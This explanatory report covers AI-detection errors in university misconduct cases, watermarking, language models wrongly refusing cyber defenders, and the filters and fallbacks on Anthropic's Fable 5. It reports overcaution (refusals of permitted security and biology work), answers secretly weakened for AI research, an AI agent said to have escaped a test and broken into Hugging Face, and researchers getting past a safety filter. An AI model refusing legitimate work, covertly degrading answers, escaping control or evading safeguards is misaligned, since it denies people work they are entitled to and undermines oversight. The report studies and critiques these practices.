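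The OIA published six case summaries in July 2025. In one, an autistic student whose work was flagged by AI-detection software received a mark of zero, despite describing their planning and notes. The same software had flagged an earlier essay, which the university had accepted as the student's own work. According to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025), the OIA upheld the complaint because the university had not properly considered this evidence. The university then reviewed the case again and found no misconduct.

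The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* describes a university that upheld a misconduct charge against a postgraduate whose essay contained apparently invented references, even though the student supplied earlier drafts and the correct sources. The university agreed to reconsider after the OIA questioned its lack of detailed reasons. False references are much more specific evidence than a style score because anyone can check them, though careless note-taking can also produce them.

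The OIA also sided with universities on some points. In another case it found fault with how a university had treated an international student's Turnitin result, but accepted a separate finding of collusion. It also rejected a complaint from an MBA student who had used a detector to argue that AI wrote the feedback on a dissertation. The OIA thought it reasonable to give more weight to the marker's account of how they had worked. Like appeals against online platforms, these few complaints do not measure how often the original decisions are wrong.

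An American student has also won in court. Turnitin gave his essay an AI-writing score of 100%, and Adelphi University in New York found him guilty of a violation and rejected his appeal. According to Mondaq's *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, he sued under a state law that lets courts review arbitrary decisions. The court ruled in January 2026. Because Adelphi is a private university, that law gave him a protection that constitutional due process normally would not.

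### Handling an uncertain score

Turnitin shows an asterisk instead of a number when its software marks between 1% and 19% of a text as AI-written, which discourages instructors from reading too much into a few highlighted sentences. Chechitelli's *Understanding the false positive rate for sentences* puts the company's false positive rate below 1% for documents scoring 20% or more, and at around 4% for sentences. She explains the second figure as the chance that a highlighted sentence was flagged by mistake. That would make it a share of highlighted sentences, not of human-written ones, so the two rates are not comparable.

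Withholding low scores does not help students whose whole essay resembles AI writing, such as the paramedic student whose score was 84%. A high score is also easy to misread, because it estimates how much of the text is AI-written, not the probability that the student cheated. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* says that the software flags only passages that reach a 98% confidence threshold, but that universities were still asking how Turnitin calculates that confidence.

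Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution set the highest false positive rate it will accept, which they call a policy cap. It would then adjust each detector's threshold to stay within the cap on human-written texts, and choose the detector that misses the least AI writing. The institution could base the cap on how much harm each kind of mistake does, as a bank can with card payments. In their test, only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed much less once the cap rose to 1%.

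Choosing a detector by capping its false positive rate is better than comparing advertised accuracy, but the cap's reliability depends on the texts used to set it. The strictest cap in the test was 0.01%, which with 1,992 human passages means flagging none of them. Even a detector that meets this cap could have an actual false positive rate of about 0.15%. The AI texts matter too. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested detectors on AI passages that imitated particular authors, and Pangram and GPTZero each missed about 10%.

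A cap on the average rate of wrongful flags can also hide a higher rate for second-language writers. If they submit 10% of essays, a detector could wrongly flag 8% of theirs and still meet a 1% cap, provided it wrongly flagged only 0.2% of everyone else's. A university could prevent this by requiring the detector to meet the cap separately for each group. Even at a 1% rate, a student who submits 30 essays over a degree has a 26% chance of at least one wrongful flag if the mistakes are independent.

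Many universities say that a flag should only start an inquiry. Melbourne requires staff to consider other evidence before reporting misconduct, but interviews by its student magazine, Farrago, suggest that staff often treat the flag itself as evidence. A conversation with the student helps most if it happens soon after submission and the instructor explains what looked suspicious. OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) describes the case of an international student who performed badly in a viva, an oral examination on the submitted work, and complained that they had forgotten some of the work because so much time had passed. The OIA upheld the complaint, finding that the university had relied too heavily on the viva.

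A viva tests whether students understand their work, which is only indirect evidence of who wrote it. A nervous student speaking a second language may explain her own essay poorly, while someone who has studied an AI's essay may explain it well. A viva is still far better than acting on a detector's score, because it lets the student supply facts that the score doesn't reflect.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI developer puts in its model's text. The developer can then check for that pattern instead of guessing from style. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* says the company has signed the European Union's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, and that Claude models released on or after 2 August 2026 carry watermarks from launch. The company has also been adding them to older models.

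The watermark influences which word Claude picks when several would do, as TechSpot explains. In a simplified version, a secret key selects one of two equally good wordings at each of 100 points in an essay, and Claude always uses the selected one. A person who doesn't know the key matches about 50 by chance, and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of matching 75 or more. If a student takes Claude's essay and chooses again at random at half of the points, about 75 will still match. With only ten points, about one person in a thousand would match all of them by luck, so a short passage can't provide reliable evidence.

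A writer's vocabulary or first language doesn't change the odds that a watermark detector will wrongly flag their work, because the watermark's key is unrelated to how people write. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) makes the same point, contrasting watermarks with detectors that depend on their training texts. This makes watermarks a major improvement over style scores for second-language writers.

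A watermark can't prove that a student broke a rule. Anthropic warns that text can carry Claude's watermark because someone used Claude to proofread or translate their own work. Second-language students have more reason than most to use Claude this way, so even a reliable watermark could lead to accusations against them if a university treats every watermark as proof of cheating. Whether they broke a rule depends on what the course allowed and whether they knew that.

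The absence of a watermark also does not prove that a person wrote the text. Heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove a watermark, some older Claude models do not mark text reliably under certain settings, and Claude's detector cannot rule out that another company's model wrote it. An accused student may be unable to run the check herself, because Anthropic offers watermark detection to eligible organisations, including educational ones, but does not list individual students among them.

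## Language models that refuse cyber defenders

AI developers train language models to refuse requests that would help someone break into a computer. People who protect computers often need the same information as attackers and ask for it in the same words, so models sometimes refuse them too. In a study of requests from a student cyber defence competition, models from 2024 refused about one in eight. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of permitted security work, its models refused between 0.4% and 11% of requests.

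### How a model learns to refuse

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually train models to refuse requests. A developer writes a policy on what the model may help with, then trains the model on examples based on that policy, some written by people and some by software. The same model that writes the answers therefore also decides when to refuse. Some developers add separate filters, which can block a request that the model would have answered.

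The violation is attacking a computer the user has no right to enter. The model usually can't check who owns the computer, so it bases its decision on the content of the request. But defenders routinely make requests that look like an attacker's. For example, someone cleaning up a hacked server and the intruder who hacked it both need to know how the intruder's program survives a restart.

Defenders also have to carry out attacks themselves. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026) that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. An apparent weakness may be out of an attacker's reach or depend on a rare configuration. Repeating the attack after a fix shows whether the fix works.

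### 2,390 requests from a student competition

In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams protect live computer systems against professional attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. They examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, all models from 2024. Each conversation had one request and one answer.

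Software counted the refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, such as "I'm unable to" or a warning that something was "potentially harmful". The researchers treated every refusal as wrongful because the requests came from an authorized event. By this count, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%.

| Type of request | Share refused |
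|---|---|
| Contains a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Contains none of these words | 11.2% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a computer's settings to make it harder to attack, so the highest rate was for work that is mainly defensive. Because the study included no requests from real attackers, it can't show whether Claude's higher rate of wrongful refusals came with fewer missed violations.

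### Most refused requests contained no suspicious word

The researchers looked for 11 words associated with attacks and found that models refused requests containing them 2.72 times as often as other requests. Because this compares different requests rather than the same request with and without the words, it does not establish that the words themselves caused the refusals. For example, a student who writes "exploit" may also be asking for something riskier.

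The 11 words were also rare. Based on the published percentages, only about 118 requests contained any of them, and the models refused about 36 of those. Nearly nine in ten refused requests contained none of the words.

Campbell and colleagues also tested how well different features of a request predicted a refusal. They used AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen refused request above a randomly chosen answered one, so guessing scores 0.5. The suspicious words and claims of authorisation together scored only 0.572, while a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.827.

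The models were therefore doing more than matching words. They had probably learned to refuse requests similar in overall meaning to harmful ones, which include much defensive work. Judging requests by meaning is subtler than checking them against a list of words, but it still does not distinguish a defender from an attacker who asks the same question.

### Helpful answers counted as refusals

To check the software's count, three of the researchers read 200 answers and decided by majority vote which were refusals. The software's labels matched theirs 80% of the time. It labelled 50% of the answers as refusals, compared with 35% for the researchers. These figures imply that 35 of the 100 answers the software labelled as refusals were not refusals, and that it missed five refusals among the other 100.

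The overall refusal rate may be about right, although the researchers conclude that their rates are upper bounds. That conclusion does not follow from their sample, which is hardly typical, because the software found refusals in 50% of it but in only 12.2% of all the answers. If the sample's error rates applied to the full set, about 189 of the 291 counted refusals would be real, and the software would have missed about 105 others. The total would be 294, almost the same as the original count, even though more than a third of the counted refusals would not be real.

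The differences between tasks are less reliable. The software counted any answer containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, even if the model was helpfully describing a suspicious file. Such answers are probably most common in malware analysis, so the 34.3% refusal rate for that task may be too high. The software also sorted requests by keyword and put each one in the first category that matched, so a request to harden a server against ransomware would count as malware analysis.

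### When honest explanation makes matters worse

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned authorisation, for example by saying they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of requests in which they did not. Among requests containing a suspicious word, the models refused 50% of those that mentioned authorisation and 28.7% of those that did not. But the 50% appears to represent only five refusals out of ten requests.

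Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorisation may alert the model that a request is sensitive, or may resemble the false claims that attackers make. Alternatively, students may have mentioned their permission mainly when they were asking for something that sounded dangerous. The software also counted phrases such as "our network" and "competition" as signs of authorisation, although a student could use either without claiming permission.

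The researchers therefore had the claims removed from the requests and tried the same tasks again. The refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the first comparison because the tasks stayed the same. But the researchers describe rewording the requests that models had refused, and they don't report resending those requests unchanged as a control.

A control matters because a model can answer the same request differently each time. Security professionals told InternetUA that a model may answer a request in full one day and refuse it another. Some of the refusals would probably have disappeared on a second try without the rewording, and the whole drop was only about ten refusals. The rewording may also have changed more than the claim of authorisation. The study is fairly good evidence that mentioning authorisation did not help with these models, but weaker evidence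 that it did harm.

Giving such claims little weight is reasonable because anyone can type one and an attacker loses nothing by lying. For a similar reason, TSA refused to accept doctors' letters from travellers with metal implants. Linder and colleagues also consider stated purpose an unreliable basis for refusal, because malicious users may hide their intentions.

How well a claim of permission identifies attackers depends on how often attackers and defenders each make it. Suppose 1,000 people ask a sensitive question, and 10 of them are attackers and the rest are defenders. If 20% of each group say they have permission, 1% of the people making the claim are attackers, the same share as in the whole group. If 60% of the attackers say it instead, 6 attackers and 198 defenders make the claim. A person who makes it is then more likely to be an attacker than a person who doesn't, but 97% of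 the people who make it are still defenders.

If a model is more likely to refuse when users explain themselves, defenders lose one of the few ways they have to contest a refusal. They would do better to say less, which would leave the model with less information for a useful and safe answer. It is reasonable to ignore a claim that nobody can check, but much harder to justify counting it against the user, unless attackers make the claim so much more often than defenders that it substantially changes the risk. Verified access avoids the problem by checking the claim in advance.

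### Judging what the answer would do

Linder and colleagues, most of whom work at the security company Irregular, propose that developers base refusals on a request's technical content. Experts would ignore the stated purpose and rate each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the answer would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
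- how much the answer could improve security
- how often legitimate users make such a request.

For example, asking a model to check a private program for unused code contributes nothing to an attack, and asking it to check for common security flaws contributes a little. Asking it to write an attack based on those flaws contributes much more, and asking it to find victims and attack them covers nearly the whole attack. Each developer would decide how much risk to accept.

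Under such a policy, a defender's explanation would neither help nor harm her. But the ratings depend on expert judgement and can miss harm that builds up over several requests, so Linder and colleagues recommend additional controls. The framework also treats rarity as a possible sign of malice, which works against legitimate users with unusual needs. Someone investigating a break-in, for example, may need help that few defenders ever ask for.

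### Newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 measures wrongful refusals separately from missed violations. The company gave its coding agent, Claude Code, 61 security requests that its policy permits and 61 that it forbids, and ran each one ten times. It tested without the additional safeguards that may apply when customers use the model, so the results mainly reflect what the model learned in training to refuse.

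| Model | Permitted requests refused | Malicious requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7% | 76.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 10.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.2% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.5% | 92.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.4% | 90.3% |

Sonnet 5 refused many more malicious requests than Sonnet 4.6, but it also refused about three times as many permitted ones. Mythos 5 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and almost no permitted ones. Better protection against attackers therefore doesn't always require more wrongful refusals.

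The difference matters a lot when attackers are rare. If 10 of 1,000 security requests were malicious and these rates applied, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 9 malicious requests and 84 permitted ones, so only about one in ten of its refusals would be correct. Mythos 5 would also refuse about 9 malicious requests but only 4 permitted ones, so about seven in ten of its refusals would be correct.

The test was so small that one permitted request refused every time would add 1.6 percentage points to a model's rate. Anthropic decided which requests were permitted, so the test can't show whether Anthropic's policy forbids too much. The rates are not directly comparable with Scale AI's 12.2% because the requests and counting method were different.

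In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of wrongful refusal of any recent model. This is also encouraging, but the finding covers harmless requests in general rather than cyber defense in particular.

The effect of claiming authorisation may also have changed. In tests about elections, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 was sometimes more receptive than Sonnet 4.6 to potentially harmful requests presented as authorised testing, though the answers gave no meaningful help in the cases Anthropic reviewed. This is the opposite of Scale AI's finding, and it illustrates the risk of believing unverified claims.

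Other recent models still have trouble distinguishing offensive wording from harmful intent. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, asked four models to classify texts under separate rules about offensive wording, harmful intent and practical instructions. The models often flagged mild, joking or quoted language as unsafe. On one set of public comments, GPT-5.2 flagged 94% of the comments that broke the wording rule but 33% of those with harmful intent. On another dataset, it flagged 90% of the texts with harmful intent. The labels treated as correct came largely from another AI model's scores, and the study tested moderation, not refusals.

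These results don't establish whether suspicious words or claims of authorisation still make current models refuse defenders more often. Researchers could test this directly by sending the same requests many times, with and without a claim of authorisation, and having people judge the answers. They should also send malicious requests with the same claims, because otherwise a model that accepted every claim would look ideal.

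### An investigation that the models would not help with

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) identifies the intruder as an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that investigators tried to use leading commercial models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests.

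The dangerous text in these requests was the attacker's, and the investigators were quoting it to find out what had happened. They switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on their own computers. Hugging Face did not name the models that failed, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable. In its account, Hugging Face doesn't say whether the models refused or separate filters stopped the requests, so the case is evidence of wrongful blocking but not necessarily of trained refusal.

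Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco Talos, says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face does not say how long the switch took, but reports that the AI analysis eventually did in hours what would usually take days. A company with less experience running its own models might have had to do the work by hand. Campbell and colleagues worry more about autonomous defence software, which may have nobody to step in after a refusal and could report a task as complete while leaving a system exposed. Their study did not test such software.

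Campbell and colleagues and Bianco argue that refusals burden defenders more than attackers, because attackers can choose models with fewer restrictions. This argument is strong when an unrestricted model is nearly as capable as a restricted one. But some attackers do use restricted models, and they would also benefit if the best models helped everyone. Linder and colleagues cite the GTG-1002 attack as a case where weaknesses in refusal policies led to real harm.

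Defenders also turn to local models to keep sensitive data in-house. Crowdfense, a company that deals in undisclosed software flaws, told InternetUA that it uses its own systems to look for flaws so that the material stays under its control. Hugging Face also saw an advantage in working locally, because the stolen credentials mentioned in its logs never left the company's computers.

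## Claude Fable 5: broad filters, weaker fallbacks and verified access

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and it added separate filters to catch them. When a filter flags a request, a less capable model usually answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set the filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It has since narrowed some of the filters and let security and life science professionals apply for looser restrictions.

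### From a flagged request to a weaker model

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different restrictions. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 went at first to a small group of organisations that defend important software. At launch, Anthropic described filters for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model). A fourth safeguard, for requests about building advanced AI, at first worked without users' knowledge.

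The filters are classifiers, smaller models that sort text into permitted and restricted. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company writes rules describing both kinds of text, then trains the classifiers on examples it prepares from those rules. The classifiers check both users' requests and Fable's answers.

In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. By default, developers who connected their own software to Fable got only a reason for the refusal, but they could choose an automatic fallback instead.

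*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article published by DeepLearning.AI, reports a test that shows how much a fallback model can raise a score. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that the filters flagged, and 56% when Vals AI counted all the flagged questions as wrong. Opus 4.8 therefore correctly answered about 38% of the whole test.

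The weaker model is a poorer substitute on long tasks. In another test, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 took over. The flagged tasks may have been harder, which would explain part of the gap.

### A deliberate safety margin

Anthropic designed the cybersecurity filter to block clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, which could serve defence or attack. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the filter also blocks a band of probably harmless requests, which the company calls a safety margin. With this margin, the filter will probably still block a harmful request that the classifier rates as slightly safer than it is. Someone who finds a small weakness in the filter will also probably get help only with harmless tasks. Fable's margin was much wider than that of any earlier Claude model.

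Events soon after the launch widened the margin further. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable and Mythos after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same software flaws. It concluded that the researchers had reached only routine defensive work inside the margin.

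Anthropic trained a stricter classifier to close the gap, even though by its own account the gap had exposed nothing uniquely dangerous. The classifier blocked the researchers' method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

Anthropic blocked almost everything in biology. For earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer confident that this was enough. Harmless research can require dangerous knowledge. For example, scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom. Mythos 5 also did better than specialised software at predicting how genetic changes affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

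Anthropic could have refined the biology filter before releasing Fable, but estimates that this would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Releasing it with a broad filter let people outside biology use the model in the meantime. Biologists could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost nothing they already had, but they got a weaker tool than colleagues in other fields.

### The argument from catastrophic misuse

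Anthropic's main defence is that a single missed violation in biology could be catastrophic. Before the launch, the company had experts test whether Mythos 5 could help develop biological and chemical weapons. It concluded that the model could not replace most kinds of world-class expertise, but could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of making a new biological weapon. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of the company's next danger threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models.

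When a missed violation is this harmful, the threshold formula used for card payments justifies acting on a very small probability of harm. Suppose people send Fable 10 million biology requests, ten of them from someone trying to make a weapon. A filter that blocks all biology stops all ten, while a narrower filter blocks 1.5 million requests and stops nine. The broad filter stops one additional dangerous request, and 8.5 million more requests get weaker answers as a result.

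If each weaker answer costs the user 10 cents, the total cost is about $850,000. The broad filter is worth that cost if the tenth dangerous request has more than a one in 100,000 chance of leading to a disaster costing $85 billion. A severe pandemic could cost many times more, so the filter can be worth its cost even if such a disaster is unlikely.

But nobody knows how many dangerous requests only the broad filter would stop, or how likely an attacker is to need Fable's answer to succeed. If Opus 4.8 or a textbook would help an attacker just as much, blocking Fable's answer prevents no harm. The argument for blocking is therefore much stronger for requests to design a new virus than for requests to interpret a blood test, but the first biology filter blocked both.

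The filter also does little against a state that steals the model. Anthropic admits that a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's unrestricted biological abilities, though it does not think such states are prioritizing this. The filter is more useful against people who can't steal the model and need more help than the fallback gives them.

### Who gets the fallbacks

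Anthropic said at launch that its filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average includes sessions spent writing code or planning holidays, so the rate for biology and security work could be much higher. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or security and nearly all of them triggered the filters, along with 1% of the others, the overall rate would be about 4%.

Early tests suggest that the fallbacks were concentrated in this way. Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis, which also tests AI models, found fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. These results indicate what a scientist could expect, although test questions are not typical of what users ask.

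Security professionals had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains them, told CSO that Fable sent his routine work on incident response, detection and forensics to Opus 4.8. These were one person's first tests, but they fit Anthropic's decision to block ambiguous security work along with clear attacks. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

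### What the reductions measure

Anthropic has published several figures on how often the filters act, but they measure different things.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launched | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned with a stricter cybersecurity filter | More wrongful flags in routine coding; no figure given |
| 7 August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
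| 1 September | Fable 5.1 launched with a revised cybersecurity filter | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier to allow more harmless uses, asked experts for comments and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. People should now be able to ask Fable about lab results, symptoms and school biology with far fewer interruptions. The remaining biology fallbacks also became more useful because they went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

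In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same improvement as filters triggering 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, which is a narrower claim than a fall in all biology fallbacks. Both claims could be roughly true if elementary questions caused most of the fallbacks, but neither implies much improvement for researchers. Fable still doesn't answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design.

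Anthropic also reports the 60% figure for cybersecurity in two ways, as 60% fewer false positives in one place and as about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, its coding agent, in another. Part of the drop came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. The filter no longer has to stop those requests.

Fewer interventions need not mean a lower false positive rate. Suppose a filter flags 1,000 of 100,000 requests: 600 searches for flaws, 250 other restricted tasks and 150 ordinary coding requests flagged by mistake. If Anthropic then allows searches for flaws but changes nothing else, the filter flags only 400 requests, but these still include the same 150 mistakes.

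| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions | 1,000 | 400 |
| Permitted requests flagged by mistake | 150 | 150 |
| False positive rate, if the filter misses no restricted requests | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of flags that are correct under the rule | 85% | 62.5% |

Interventions fall by 60%, although the filter is no better at recognising permitted requests. They could also fall because frustrated defenders switched to other products, or because the filter missed more attacks. Anthropic says the new filter makes fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but doesn't separate that improvement from the effect of the new rule. The fall may also be partly due to the comparison being with July's stricter filter, if that was the one Fable 5.1 replaced.

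The looser rule still helps honest users, since a programmer who wants to find flaws in her own code benefits whether Anthropic improves the classifier or permits the task. Anthropic's counts of false positives, like Meta's precision figures, measure errors against the existing rule. Anthropic defines a false positive as a use that the classifier "is not intended to block", so the counts exclude a vaccine researcher whose request falls into a restricted category.

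As with Meta's moderation tools, a fair test would run the old and new classifiers on the same requests, judge both by the same rule and count the harmful requests each missed. The August announcement says only that the new biology filter still generally catches harmful and ambiguous requests.

### Answers weakened in secret

For requests about building advanced AI, Anthropic at first chose to weaken Fable's answers without telling the user, rather than refuse or use a visible fallback. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes the original policy, which listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity and retraining a small part of the model. The targets included work on systems for training large models and on AI chip design.

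Anthropic expected this safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. That figure excludes the filters for cybersecurity, biology and distillation. If the affected organisations sent an average number of requests, Anthropic would have weakened roughly 30% of their answers. Large AI developers probably send more than average, which would lower the share, but their risk was still far higher than 0.03%.

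Researchers objected strongly. Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect pointed out that developers would not have known whether Anthropic thought they were breaking its rules (Zeff, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). He added that secret weakening could interfere with outside testing of AI models. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage".

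About a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8, and developers using their own software would get a reason for any refusal. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly and make very few mistakes. Anthropic called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". Zeff reports that the visible version would flag more harmless requests.

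Visibility therefore has a drawback, but a hidden mistake can do much more damage than a visible one. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly weakens 100 answers and each user loses five hours following the bad advice, for a total of 500 hours. If a visible safeguard makes 300 mistakes but each user loses only ten minutes finding another tool, the total is 50 hours. Users can also report a visible mistake. With a hidden safeguard, outsiders can't check whether mistakes are as rare as the company says, and anyone doing AI research has reason to wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

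In Claude Code, the other fallbacks were harder to notice than Anthropic's promise of visibility suggests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Code recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. An automated program that reads only the answer could easily miss the switch.

Whether Anthropic should restrict AI research at all remained in dispute after it made the safeguard visible. The company worries about speeding up developers who may have weaker safeguards. It also told Fortune that it wants to protect the American lead in advanced chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast.ai, replied that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research, so the restriction would concentrate power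 without stopping progress.

Both arguments have some force. Helping less careful developers could add to the danger, even if Anthropic also adds to it. But the restriction limits Anthropic's competitors, which gives the company a commercial reason to interpret it broadly, so an outside check on which requests Anthropic flags would be more valuable here than for the biology filter.

### Verified access for security work

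Since October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has offered three levels of access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, with looser cybersecurity filters at each level.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and attack tools | Authorised test attacks on critical infrastructure |
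| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check and a description of the work | Proof of an established testing team or firm | Authority to test critical systems |
| Target wait | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |
| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |

Individuals applying for Defense Access need official photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations need registration details and basic account security. For Red Team Access, a testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and supply evidence of recent work for a client.

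Anthropic asks for evidence it can check independently and says a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. Applicants who qualify for a lower level can use it while they wait for a higher one, and anyone turned down can apply again after seven days. Anthropic warns that the filters may still block some permitted work even after approval. Approved users must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and security firms need separate approval to use the program for clients.

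The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives vetted researchers access to Mythos 5.1 with filters designed for professional research. The other safeguards stay in place. By 1 September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants and expected to open enrolment to more scientists soon. Its announcement did not specify access levels or waiting times.

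OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber also depends on prior approval. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, its Daybreak Blue level covers only the approved person or service, and only for the approved project, model and product. Daybreak Red requires a separate approval. The page does not list the evidence required or give a target waiting time.

The same page describes a harsher response to suspicious activity than Anthropic's fallback. If a customer's traffic exceeds certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the model. A company that hasn't given each of its users a separate identifier may lose access for everyone. Customers who think this is a mistake and can't wait out the seven-day restriction must contact support. A wrongful flag by OpenAI could stop a whole team's work for days, whereas one by Anthropic usually means a weaker answer to one request.

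### A developer who wanted to check his own project

Verified access does not suit everyone who needs an exemption. In November 2026, a software engineer wrote in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) that he had asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. He reports that Claude found one, which took a single line to fix, before the safeguards stopped the work and Claude referred him to the verification program. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download.

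The engineer did not say which Claude model he was using. If it was Fable 5.1, Anthropic's own rule should have allowed him to look for flaws in source code, so the flag may have been a mistake. This is one person's account, though more than 500 readers of the technology forum Hacker News upvoted his post.

Anthropic's usage policy, in force since 12 November, permits security research on systems that people own or operate. Under the policy, a block is not in itself a violation. This is an important protection for people whose harmless work often triggers the filter, because they don't build up a record of offences as they might on Facebook, but it doesn't get their blocked requests answered.

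He could have applied for Defense Access, which requires an identity check and a two-day wait. That may be reasonable for a professional who does this work every week, but it is a lot to ask of someone spending one evening checking a personal project, especially since he would also have to let Anthropic keep data that might describe flaws he had not yet fixed. Anthropic says people don't need the program for everyday secure development, so a more accurate filter would be the better remedy in his case.

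### People who cannot qualify

Individuals can get only Defense Access, however skilled they are. To get broader access, a self-employed tester who carries out authorised attacks for clients would have to set up a firm. She would then have to wait until it was a year old, unless she had one of the stronger forms of proof in its name. People on Anthropic's free plan cannot apply.

Students are in a similar position. Those in the cyber defence competition could apply individually for Defense Access if they had paid accounts. Students learning to carry out attacks in a course would probably need their university to apply and prove that it had an established testing team. OpenAI's biology requirements are even harder for people working alone to meet. It asks for an organisational affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, and its *Life Science Research Special Access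 Program* is limited to select institutions with service agreements.

Access can also depend on nationality. Anthropic initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. But its October rules for the cyber program accept passports and national identity cards, and do not list American nationality as a requirement. The export controls in June applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable and Mythos for everyone until the government lifted the controls.

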